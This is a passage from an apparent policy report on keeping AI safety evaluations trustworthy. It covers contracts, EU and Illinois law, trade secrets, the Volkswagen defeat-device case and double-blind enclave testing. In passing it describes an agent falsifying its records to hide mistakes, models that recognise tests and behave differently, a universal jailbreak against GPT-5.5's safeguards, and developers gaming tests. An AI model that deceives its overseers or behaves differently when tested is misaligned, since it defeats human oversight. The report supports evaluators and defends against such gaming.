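A developer may also want to check the evaluator's work. OpenAI considers faulty questions common enough to treat as a standard risk, and errors in FrontierMath support this view. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch released a new version of the benchmark in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Five months earlier, it had found faults in two Tier 4 problems and raised the scores of several OpenAI models. A developer that delayed a release because of a bad score would reasonably want to know whether the questions were sound.

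These reasons don't all require the same records. To detect a stolen login, a developer may need only the account name, the time and the number of requests, and can discard the text. To detect misuse, an automatic filter can check each prompt as it arrives and store only a warning. The evaluator can keep the full transcripts and hand over the relevant part after an incident. If the developer won't accept that, it could keep the text for a short period, such as 30 days, in a store that only its security staff can open. Thirty days would have been more than enough for the Institute's incident, but someone could copy the questions in that time.

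If a developer disputes some questions, the evaluator could show it only those and then stop using them. This would make mistakes easy to find, but a developer could dispute many sound questions just to see them. The parties could cap the number of disputed questions or have an independent expert check them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. They expect developers to dislike giving up that much control.

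If developer staff see test material, the contract can name them and bar them from training models, choosing versions or tuning filters. Otherwise a researcher who remembers the questions could write similar ones without copying anything. This separation is hard to maintain in a small company, and people change jobs. But if the evaluator later suspects a leak, an investigator can start with the people named in the contract.

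A deletion clause should cover the logs, their backups and any datasets staff have built from them, except for records the law requires the developer to keep. The developer should delete this material before it next collects training data, because deleting a transcript doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. A senior employee should confirm the deletion in writing.

### Fixing a fault without training to the test

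Evaluators want developers to fix the faults that testing finds. The AI Security Institute gives the example of improving safeguards after feedback on particular attacks, and OpenAI says that testing by the Institute and CAISI led to improvements in its systems. A contract that banned such fixes would protect the test but leave the people it is meant to keep safe at greater risk. But if the developer trains on the items that revealed a fault, the model may learn to pass those items while the fault remains.

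SecureBio's summary statistics protect the test, but a score of 62% doesn't show a developer what went wrong. The Institute says it still has to work out with companies how much to share so that they can fix problems without learning its full method.

One solution is to separate the description of a fault from the test items that revealed it. The following wording is illustrative and doesn't come from a real agreement.

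> 1. "Test Material" means the Evaluator's prompts, tasks, answer keys and marking rules, the Model's outputs in response to them, the score on any single item, and anything a person or program makes from these, except Fault Reports and Repair Examples.
> 2. The Developer shall not use Test Material to train any model, to choose between versions of a model, to build or tune a filter, or to recognise the Evaluator's requests.
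> 3. The Evaluator shall describe each serious fault in a Fault Report. The Developer may use a Fault Report for any safety purpose, including delaying a release or writing its own training data.
> 4. If the Developer cannot reproduce a fault from the Fault Report, the Evaluator shall supply Repair Examples. The Developer may train on these, and the Evaluator shall not count them towards any later score.
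> 5. The Developer shall record how it made the data used for a repair, and shall let the Evaluator retest the repaired version on items the Developer has not received before.

When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that got past them for all the harmful requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI already knew the requests, so only the method was secret. A Fault Report that recorded only the jailbreak's existence would not give OpenAI enough information to fix it. Under clause 4, the Institute would hand over the method as a Repair Example, and OpenAI could train its filters on it. Under clause 5, the Institute would then try related attacks that it had kept back. If the new filter recognised only the original wording, the Institute would probably discover this in the retest. The Institute would lose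 one attack from its collection, but that seems worthwhile to fix a weakness that real attackers could use.

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 private scenarios and finds that an agent falsifies its records in 30% of them, usually to hide a mistake. The evaluator writes this in a Fault Report. The developer's staff then write 5,000 training scenarios of their own about honest record-keeping, which clause 3 allows. If an engineer instead gave ten of the evaluator's transcripts to a language model and asked for 5,000 similar scenarios, training on them would break clause 2.

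The two sets of training data might look much alike, and an outsider could often tell them apart only from the record that clause 5 requires, which the developer writes. The retest is therefore a better guide to whether the repair worked. If the rate of falsification falls to 3% on the original 200 scenarios but only to 24% on new ones, the model has mostly learned the old test. If the rate falls to about 5% on both, the developer has probably fixed most of the fault, even if it broke the contract to do so. The new scenarios should differ in style from the old ones. Otherwise, the model may behave well only because it recognises a test.

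The wording of these terms depends on how much detail the evaluator puts in the Fault Report. "The agent is sometimes dishonest" is too vague to act on, but a full description of the scenarios would let the developer rebuild the test. If the fault could hurt people soon, the evaluator should lean towards giving too much detail, since it can write new scenarios afterwards.

### Proving a breach and making it costly

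After Besiroglu mentioned the verbal agreement, one commenter told Epoch to get it in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. A mathematician who had contributed to FrontierMath wasn't sure a written promise would be much better. The mathematician asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept it, and added that people often train on test data without noticing. Someone replied that a written promise would at least expose the company to more legal risk if a whistleblower came forward.

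The evidence of a breach of contract is in the developer's training data, logs and internal messages, but the evaluator normally sees only scores. A suspicious score may have an innocent explanation, such as a real improvement in the model or a copy of the questions on the public web. Statistical tests can strengthen a suspicion but rarely show who used the questions or why. Screening is even harder to prove, because choosing between model versions leaves no evidence in the training data.

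An audit clause can give an auditor the right to search training data for the evaluator's questions, check who opened the logs, and ask staff how they chose the released version. A developer would be reluctant to let the evaluator do this, so the two could appoint an independent auditor who reports only whether there was a breach. The auditor might still miss paraphrased questions, and would depend on the developer to disclose all its datasets. The clause would be more useful if it required the developer to preserve its records as soon as the evaluator raised a reasonable suspicion of a breach.

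Even with proof, the evaluator would struggle to show how much money it had lost. A court normally awards damages for the claimant's own loss, and a non-profit evaluator loses no sales when a developer trains on its test. It could claim the cost of writing a new test. A LessWrong commenter found job advertisements that suggested Epoch paid between $300 and $1,000 per problem. At those rates, replacing all 300 original problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000 in authors' fees, plus staff and checking costs. That would hardly deter a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model. Members of the public are the most likely to suffer from a misleading safety score, but they aren't parties to the contract.

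The parties can agree in advance on a fixed payment for any breach, so they don't have to argue over losses later. In many legal systems, though, a court may refuse to enforce a sum that is far out of proportion to the interest it protects. Trade secret law might also offer a remedy in some cases. Even so, an evaluator may be unwilling to sue, because it needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

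Remedies that don't depend on financial loss would suit evaluators better. The contract could require a developer in breach to correct any published score, pay for replacement questions and allow a retest. It could also let the evaluator announce the breach and withdraw its result, despite any duty of confidentiality. If the developer refuses an audit, the contract could let the evaluator publish the refusal next to the score. A developer may find it much harder to explain that refusal than to pay for a few hundred replacement questions, which it can easily afford.

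## What does the law require of developers and protect for evaluators?

A contract protects an evaluator only if the developer signs it, but the European Union's regulator can evaluate models without the developer's consent. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. According to the Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider is obeying the Act, if the provider's documents haven't settled the question. It can also investigate "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models.

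The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. It came into force on 10 August 2026.

### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue", in which it asks the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. If the Commission then wants to use the model, it issues a decision that sets a deadline and states the fines for refusing. Article 2 of the regulation requires this decision to specify the tools, components and conditions of access. The decision can also set minimum speeds, which would prevent a provider from limiting the Commission to a few requests a minute.

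The access must suit the aims of the evaluation. It may include the API, the source code, the model's weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the wording doesn't rule out more. This can be deeper than the AL3 access described earlier, which doesn't require the developer to hand over the weights. But the Commission couldn't justify such access for every test. For example, a provider could reasonably object to handing over the weights for a test that only involves asking the model biology questions, because the test can be run without them.

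Providers must also ensure that the access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A filter that blocked most test prompts would probably break this rule, and a condition that banned testers from trying to bypass the safeguards might too. The regulation doesn't define "materially", so smaller obstacles may be lawful.

Article 2 also lets the Commission require the provider to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Private evaluators have to negotiate for such a promise and can't easily check that the developer has kept it. The regulation doesn't specify how the Commission would check either, but inspectors with employee-level access to the hosting computers could at least look for such logging.

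### The experts' duties

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 3 requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier work for the Commission, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The journal *PNAS* uses a 48-month period, while the AEF-1 checklist covers only simultaneous work.

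These are factors to weigh, and a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Automatic disqualification would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, such as METR, which worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 2026.

Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain good information security throughout the appointment. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information or whose independence is in serious doubt. The provider can also object to an expert it considers unqualified or biased. This right is fair to the provider, but it means the provider learns who is testing its model. If the expert has published its methods, the provider can guess what the test will look like.

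### No express ban on training or screening

Articles 2 to 4 cover access and the choice of experts. They do not expressly ban a provider from training a model on what it learns about a test, or from using that knowledge to choose between model versions or tune a filter. The confidentiality duties in Article 3 bind the experts, not the provider. Other rules may restrict some of these uses.

| What a provider might do | Rule that could apply | Possible weakness |
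|---|---|---|
| Keep the prompts and train on them | The Commission's power to have logging disabled | The Commission has to use the power, and the provider's staff may still learn about the test in other ways |
| Send the Commission's requests to a weaker model or through a special filter | The ban on constraints that materially impede the evaluation | The provider could argue that a filter which makes the model look safer doesn't restrict access |
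| Submit a version that happened to score well | The Commission's decision, which specifies the components it wants | The Commission has to verify that it received the version on sale |
| Train on questions in the expert's usual style | The general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | The provider can describe this as ordinary safety training |

The regulation does restrict the use of test material in one situation. If the Commission moves towards fining a provider, the provider has a right to see the evidence, which might include test items. Under Article 8, the provider may use documents from the Commission's file only for those proceedings and related ones, which rules out training on them. The Commission can black out confidential passages in the provider's copy and show the full text only to named outside lawyers and technical experts. An expert who contributes a private test should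 mark it as confidential and be ready to explain why. If the expert doesn't respond when the Commission asks for this, the Commission may treat the test as not confidential.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access, gives misleading answers to a formal request for information, or breaks its other duties under the Act. The Act doesn't list training on a test as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that doing so broke one of these rules. For example, Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a provider that relied on a score it knew to be inflated has arguably not done so. The case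 would be simpler if the provider had also given a false answer to a formal question about its training data.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The long period is useful because a leak may only be discovered when an employee leaves or a later model reproduces the test questions. The Commission can also keep a model off the market while it investigates if the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage and there is initial evidence of an infringement.

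Private evaluators don't have these powers. When METR or SecureBio tests a model under an agreement with its developer, it can't use Article 2 to demand the weights or have logging disabled. It would benefit from these powers only if the Commission appointed it.

### Outside evaluation under the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more useful for evaluators working with developers. Developers that sign its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They also promise not to undermine these evaluations by storing or analysing the test prompts or the model's replies, unless the evaluators expressly allow it.

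Read literally, this promise would require a developer to get permission even to leave its normal safety filters on, because they analyse every prompt. Evaluators who want to test the product that customers use would usually agree. But they should word the permission narrowly, because a general permission to keep prompts "for security" would remove most of the protection.

The sentence on storing and analysing doesn't mention training, but a developer that obeyed it would have no prompts to train on. The sentence wouldn't stop a developer from using the scores in the evaluator's report to choose between model versions, or from training on similar questions it wrote itself.

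A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create materially different risks. The developer can run those benchmarks itself, and the exemption gives it a reason to want low scores. The exemption is unlikely to cover a new frontier model, because the developer will usually want to advertise that the model outperforms the last one.

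The Code also excuses a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Signing the Code is optional, but a company subject to the AI Act's systemic-risk obligations must meet them in some other way if it doesn't sign. In their introductory statement to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. They assumed the systemic-risk obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

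The Code isn't a contract between the developer and the evaluator, so if a signatory kept an evaluator's prompts, the evaluator might only be able to complain to the AI Office. The evaluator would be in a stronger position if it had copied the Code's promise into its access agreement.

The Code requires outside evaluators to have relevant expertise and good information security, and to agree to protect commercial secrets. The AI Office is now working on more detailed requirements. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts to help define how qualified and independent these evaluators should be. Experts from 19 organisations attended the resulting workshop on 15 July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, describes plans for a system that scores evaluators on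 their qualifications and independence.

Under the AI Office's approach, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. METR could find it difficult to meet the operational criterion because it relies on free model access. Workshop participants asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The Office says its views may change, so evaluators can't yet treat them as settled. This approach also doesn't apply to experts the Commission appoints itself.

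### The Illinois audit law

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement doesn't begin until 1 January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits of companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor to check whether it complies with the law. The auditor examines the company's conduct and doesn't have to test the model, though a careful auditor might repeat some of the company's tests before relying on them.

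Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company can restrict note-taking and copying, or make the auditor read documents on its premises.

The Act gives the auditor's methods no similar protection from the company. The auditor must describe its methodology in a report, and the company keeps an unredacted copy and publishes a redacted one. The company can redact its own trade secrets and can also redact for public safety, which would cover dangerous biology questions, but the Act doesn't list the auditor's trade secrets as a reason for redaction. If the auditor's working papers reach state officials, the public can't obtain them through a freedom-of-information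 request. An auditor who uses private test items should therefore describe the method in general terms and leave the items out of the report.

Another clause comes closer to a ban on gaming. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that trained its model to fail a leaked weapons test, then published the low score as evidence of safety, would struggle to argue that it had acted in good faith. Only the state Attorney General could sue a large developer for this under the Act, so the evaluator whose test had leaked could not. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

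The audit duty might not survive until 2028. New York dropped a similar requirement from its AI law after months of negotiations, and *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) attributes the removal partly to heavy industry influence. President Trump has ordered the federal attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. But in June, before Pritzker signed the bill, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that the White House had given no sign of taking any state to court.

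Congress could also override the Illinois law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft bill that would stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. If Congress passed it in 2027, the first audits could not take place on time. In September, the Illinois Attorney General, who would enforce the law, joined a group of 26 attorneys general in asking Congress to preserve the states' role (*Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026).

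### Can a private test be a trade secret?

An evaluator may also have rights in the test itself. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, both from 2016, protect information that has economic value because it is secret, if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Neither law mentions AI tests, so it is uncertain how a court would apply them.

A published benchmark isn't secret, but a set of unpublished questions could be, even if a few people have seen it in confidence. If the evaluator has published its method, only the questions and other unpublished details would qualify. Both laws allow independent creation, so a developer could read about the method and write its own questions.

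A non-profit that doesn't sell its test may still be able to show that the test has economic value. Under the US law, what matters is whether someone else could profit from using the information, and a developer could use it to gain a better score or an earlier release. The directive's preamble includes potential value and mentions harm to the holder's scientific and technical potential. The evaluator could also point to the cost of writing the test.

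Many evaluators might find it harder to show that they took reasonable steps. Besides keeping some tasks private, SecureBio adds canary strings, unique markers that can reveal when a file has entered a model's training data. A canary string is evidence that the evaluator tried to control copying, although it doesn't hide anything. Remote testing creates a bigger problem, because the evaluator sends its questions to the developer. If the contract imposes confidentiality only on the evaluator, the developer can argue that it was free to use the questions.

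Both laws forbid using a trade secret in breach of a duty to keep it confidential or limit its use. If the contract bars training and screening, doing either with a secret test could break trade secret law as well as the contract. If the contract contains no such duty, the evaluator would have to persuade a court that the circumstances implied one.

The evaluator must also control the secret. Epoch could hardly have brought such a claim against OpenAI over the original 300 FrontierMath problems, because OpenAI owned them. Evaluators should therefore check that their contracts don't transfer ownership of their tests to the developer.

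Trade secret law could make a breach more expensive for the developer than contract law does. A non-profit evaluator may have lost little money, but US courts can make the developer pay what it gained or a reasonable royalty. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, they can add as much as twice that amount. EU courts can also consider the developer's unfair profits when setting damages. Both can order a company to stop using a secret, though it isn't clear that a court would make it withdraw a model over a few hundred questions in the training data. The evaluator would still have to prove that the developer used its test.

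### Testing without an agreement

Researchers without an access agreement have to use the public version of a model, under the same terms of service as other customers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers' policies, which found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The companies' rules didn't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to look for threats to US national security, and those who did risked losing their accounts or facing legal action.

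The brief calls for safe harbours that would protect research done in good faith. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter making the same demand. They cited computer security, where companies' voluntary promises, accepted ways of reporting flaws and safeguards from the US Department of Justice protect researchers. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* asks for "robust safe harbor provisions" in future versions of the EU Code. The whistleblower rules in the Illinois law wouldn't be enough because they protect developers' own employees.

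To guard against attackers who pretend to be researchers, a safe harbour could protect only people who report serious flaws to the developer, leave other users' data alone and don't pass on dangerous answers. Developers could also require researchers to register before they start, but a developer that held the register would know whose prompts to treat differently. An independent body could keep the register instead, and confirm that someone was a researcher only after the developer had blocked their account.

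A safe harbour protects the researcher from punishment but doesn't keep the test secret, because the prompts still go to the developer's servers. However, testing through an ordinary account has an advantage over an official evaluation if the developer doesn't know who the researcher is, since it then can't use the account name to single out the test.

### Lessons from emissions law

Car regulators have already dealt with products that detect when they are being tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million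 cars worldwide contained the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

The software was already illegal under EU and US laws that ban defeat devices, which are design features that make emission controls less effective in normal driving than in the test. The laws allow exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software which improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device even if it sometimes does the same on the road.

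A similar rule would suit the AI filter described earlier, which stopped most of an evaluator's dangerous prompts but few of those from real attackers. Under the court's reasoning, the developer couldn't defend the filter by pointing to the few real attackers it stopped. The evaluator also wouldn't need to show that the developer had stolen its questions. Carmakers know the official test procedure in advance, and the law still forbids them to weaken the controls outside it.

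The comparison works less well for a model that has learned to recognise tests by itself. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect tests, but OpenAI's o3 model mentioned alignment tests more often over a part of its training that contained none. Lawmakers would have difficulty drafting a ban that covered this. A ban on deliberate features would miss it, and many developers might be unable to comply with a ban on any model that behaves differently when it identifies a likely test, because they don't know how to remove the behaviour reliably.

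A defeat-device rule also wouldn't cover training on leaked questions. A model that has memorised the answers gives the same answers to everyone, so it can pass a test without detecting it. Emissions tests don't have this problem, because the equipment measures what comes out of the exhaust. An AI evaluator has to infer what a model can do from a sample of questions, so it has to keep those questions secret.

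Evaluators also ask for special treatment. METR and SecureBio needed the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol because it behaved very differently from the public one. A rule for AI would therefore have to ban undisclosed differences between the tested and public versions, such as a filter the evaluator doesn't know about, and allow differences the developer and evaluator have agreed on.

Regulators would also need a way to detect violations. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen by using portable equipment to measure its cars' emissions on the road. An AI evaluator could similarly send the same prompts from its official account and from ordinary customer accounts, then compare the replies. If the official account got noticeably safer answers from what was supposed to be the same version, the developer would have to explain why. But this test would use up some of the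 evaluator's private questions, because every prompt sent from an ordinary account could end up in the developer's logs.

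## Can a test be run without the developer seeing it?

A contract or a law can forbid a developer from keeping an evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator usually can't check whether the developer has complied. Running the test somewhere the developer can't read it would be safer. In 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to this for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. The model ran in a secure enclave, protected hardware that runs approved code on data the machine's operator can't read.

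### Who is exposed under each arrangement

An evaluator that sends prompts to a developer's API risks revealing its test to the developer, while a developer that hands over its model's weights risks having the model leaked or stolen. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe this as the traditional trade-off in high-stakes testing. With closed models, the evaluator has nearly always taken the risk. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, knew of no outside evaluator that had received a frontier model's weights so that it could keep a test secret.

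A third possibility is an intermediary that both sides trust. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private benchmarks, describes one that hosts the model and the test on its own computers. This needs no new technology, but because the intermediary holds both the model and the test, a thief could steal both by breaking into one place.

An enclave does the intermediary's job with a machine that neither side can look inside.

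| Arrangement | Who else could read the test items | Who else could copy the weights | What the two sides have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's API** | The developer | Nobody | The developer's promise not to keep or use the prompts |
| **Weights handed to the evaluator** | Nobody | The evaluator | The evaluator's honesty and security |
| **Trusted intermediary** | The intermediary | The intermediary | The intermediary's honesty and security |
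| **Secure enclave** | Nobody, if it works as intended | Nobody, if it works as intended | The chip makers, the approved software, and the cloud operator not to collude with a chip maker |

### How an enclave evaluation works

An enclave is meant to guarantee that nobody can read the data inside it and that it is running the program its users expect. Both guarantees depend on secret numbers the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

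The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so a data centre technician who examined the memory directly would see only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

Attestation shows users what software is running. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all. The chip signs the hashes, and users compare them with the ones they expect. A user includes a fresh random number in the request so that the operator can't send back an old report.

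A fingerprint is useful only if users know which software produces it. Ideally, the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, so anyone can rebuild the file and get the same fingerprint.

These guarantees protect one customer from a cloud company, but an evaluation has two users hiding things from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic puzzle, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two balances, check that the enclave is running it, and each send in their own. The enclave outputs who is richer and deletes everything.

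An evaluation is harder because the programs may be secret too. The developer's code can reveal the model's architecture, and the evaluator's code can reveal how it scores answers. Each side can therefore hide parts of its code from the other, as long as those parts use only an approved list of basic operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues set out the full procedure for PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined that coordinates the two sides:

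1. The developer gets its weights and code ready, and the evaluator does the same with its test items and code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks for the signed fingerprints and checks them.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or test, with invented contents in the right format, for the other to practise on.
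5. Both sides upload their real material.
6. Each side reads the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side the two agreed on beforehand.

The developer approves the evaluator's code in the sixth step, so it can check that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits without reading the prompts.

### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

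*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the first trial of this method, by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute. Neither side used anything secret. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old and freely available model, instead of one of its own. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. The enclave used an NVIDIA H100, a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), in Microsoft's cloud.

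The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The rest was spent writing the evaluation code and getting both organisations to approve it. The test had only five rows, so its computing time is a poor guide to that of a real evaluation. The approvals would probably take longer if the secrets were real.

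The trial also exposed some things that a real evaluation would have to hide. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2. According to Beers and Toner (2025) in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code, though not its questions.

### The 2026 pilot with Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first two double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran one with prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other, using its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

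The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of its safety benchmark, AILuminate, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The companies that wrote them had signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons didn't share the prompts widely even within its working groups.

For the AVERI test, Google sent the model's weights into an enclave on its own cloud service. The enclave used one H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypts the main memory. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's replies, and its staff graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

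The technical report is inconsistent about what left the enclave. Its diagram shows only overall scores going to the evaluator, but AVERI's staff must have received the replies to grade them. Sending out the replies is reasonable, since an API would also have shown them to the evaluator, but it makes the guarantee weaker than the diagram implies.

The report puts the computing overhead below 5%. This figure comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, the GPU's maker, not from a measurement during the pilot. The report doesn't give the number of prompts, the running time or the price. It also gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure can work, but not of how safe Gemini is. As in 2024, the slowest part was the human work on legal agreements and code review.

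Protected GPUs have at least made the computing for such tests affordable. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes an earlier prototype that ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. Running benchmarks on it cost 21.7 times as much as on an ordinary GPU.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the pilot. Gemini depends on Google's proprietary code, and rewriting it to use only open-source components would have been too much work. Some of the code therefore went into the enclave without anyone outside Google inspecting it or restricting it to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system and get an identical file, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. The evaluators relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report.

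These weaknesses matter more because Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test. The usual argument for an enclave is that a cloud company would have to collude with a chip maker to break it. In the pilot, however, Google supplied both the code that nobody had inspected and the service that verified the enclave. The evaluators were well protected against accidents, such as prompts ending up in ordinary logs and later in training data, but less protected against deliberate cheating by Google. Using another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did, would help, but Google might not want to put its weights on a competitor's computers.

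### Flaws, tools and leaks

Attackers have extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes, and by disturbing a chip until it makes errors. Google's researchers expect people to discover more side channels, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary of their work, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026).

The software can also have flaws. The security company Trail of Bits audited an enclave system that WhatsApp uses to run AI on private messages. One lesson in the company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) is that the fingerprints must cover all critical data, and the enclave must never trust anything they leave out. If an enclave reads a settings file that has no fingerprint, for example, the operator could edit the file to turn on logging without changing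 the attestation report.

The pilot tested replies to prompts, which is the easiest case. An agent may need to search the web or download software, and any request it sends could contain part of the test. Enclaves prevent these leaks by removing or restricting outgoing connections. An evaluator could put copies of the tools and a few simulated websites inside the enclave. This would suit many programming tasks, but not tasks that need the live internet.

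Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cybersecurity tests safer, because a model that altered its own weights or test environment would change the fingerprint and halt the system. This seems optimistic. They describe a system that takes the fingerprints as the software loads, so it wouldn't detect a later change unless someone had written software to keep checking.

Model size is another difficulty. The pilot needed only one GPU, but the largest models run on many connected computers. According to the 2024 trial's report, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a proprietary system works.

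Results can leak information too. A score on 1,000 questions can take only 1,001 values, so it carries about 10 bits and reveals almost nothing about the weights. Full replies carry much more, and a developer who receives them can often guess the questions. The model's activations carry far more than the replies. If a model has 60 layers that each produce 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording all of them takes 960,000 bytes per token, or almost a gigabyte for a 1,000-token reply. A stricter limit on what leaves the enclave is therefore needed when an evaluator studies the model's internals.

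### Protected access to a model's internals

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a system for this. The model runs in an enclave, and the evaluator examines it through a standard interface that provides useful signals about its internal calculations but not its weights. Further controls govern what data can leave, to limit how much of the model an evaluator could extract. The paper describes three setups that divide trust differently, so that more developers might accept one. It describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the interface had yet to be built and tested.

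Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried a similar design. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the experiment in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. It ran on their company's enclave platform. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs and used a tool from the UK institute to copy out its activations. The enclave slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with the tool attached.

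The tool causes little of the difference. Normally the software records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce one token, and the GPU replays the recording after a single command. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so the main processor has to send each instruction separately, through a connection that an enclave encrypts.

The percentages understate the total slowdown, because giving up the recordings slows the model even without an enclave. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings, apparently for another model, a run took 0.445 seconds with neither the tool nor the enclave and 2.168 seconds with both, almost five times as long. That could be a serious problem for an evaluator with ten working days. They think the software could avoid some of the slowdown by still using recordings for the layers that the evaluator isn't examining, but they leave this as future work.

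*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a general gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

### A secret test can still mislead

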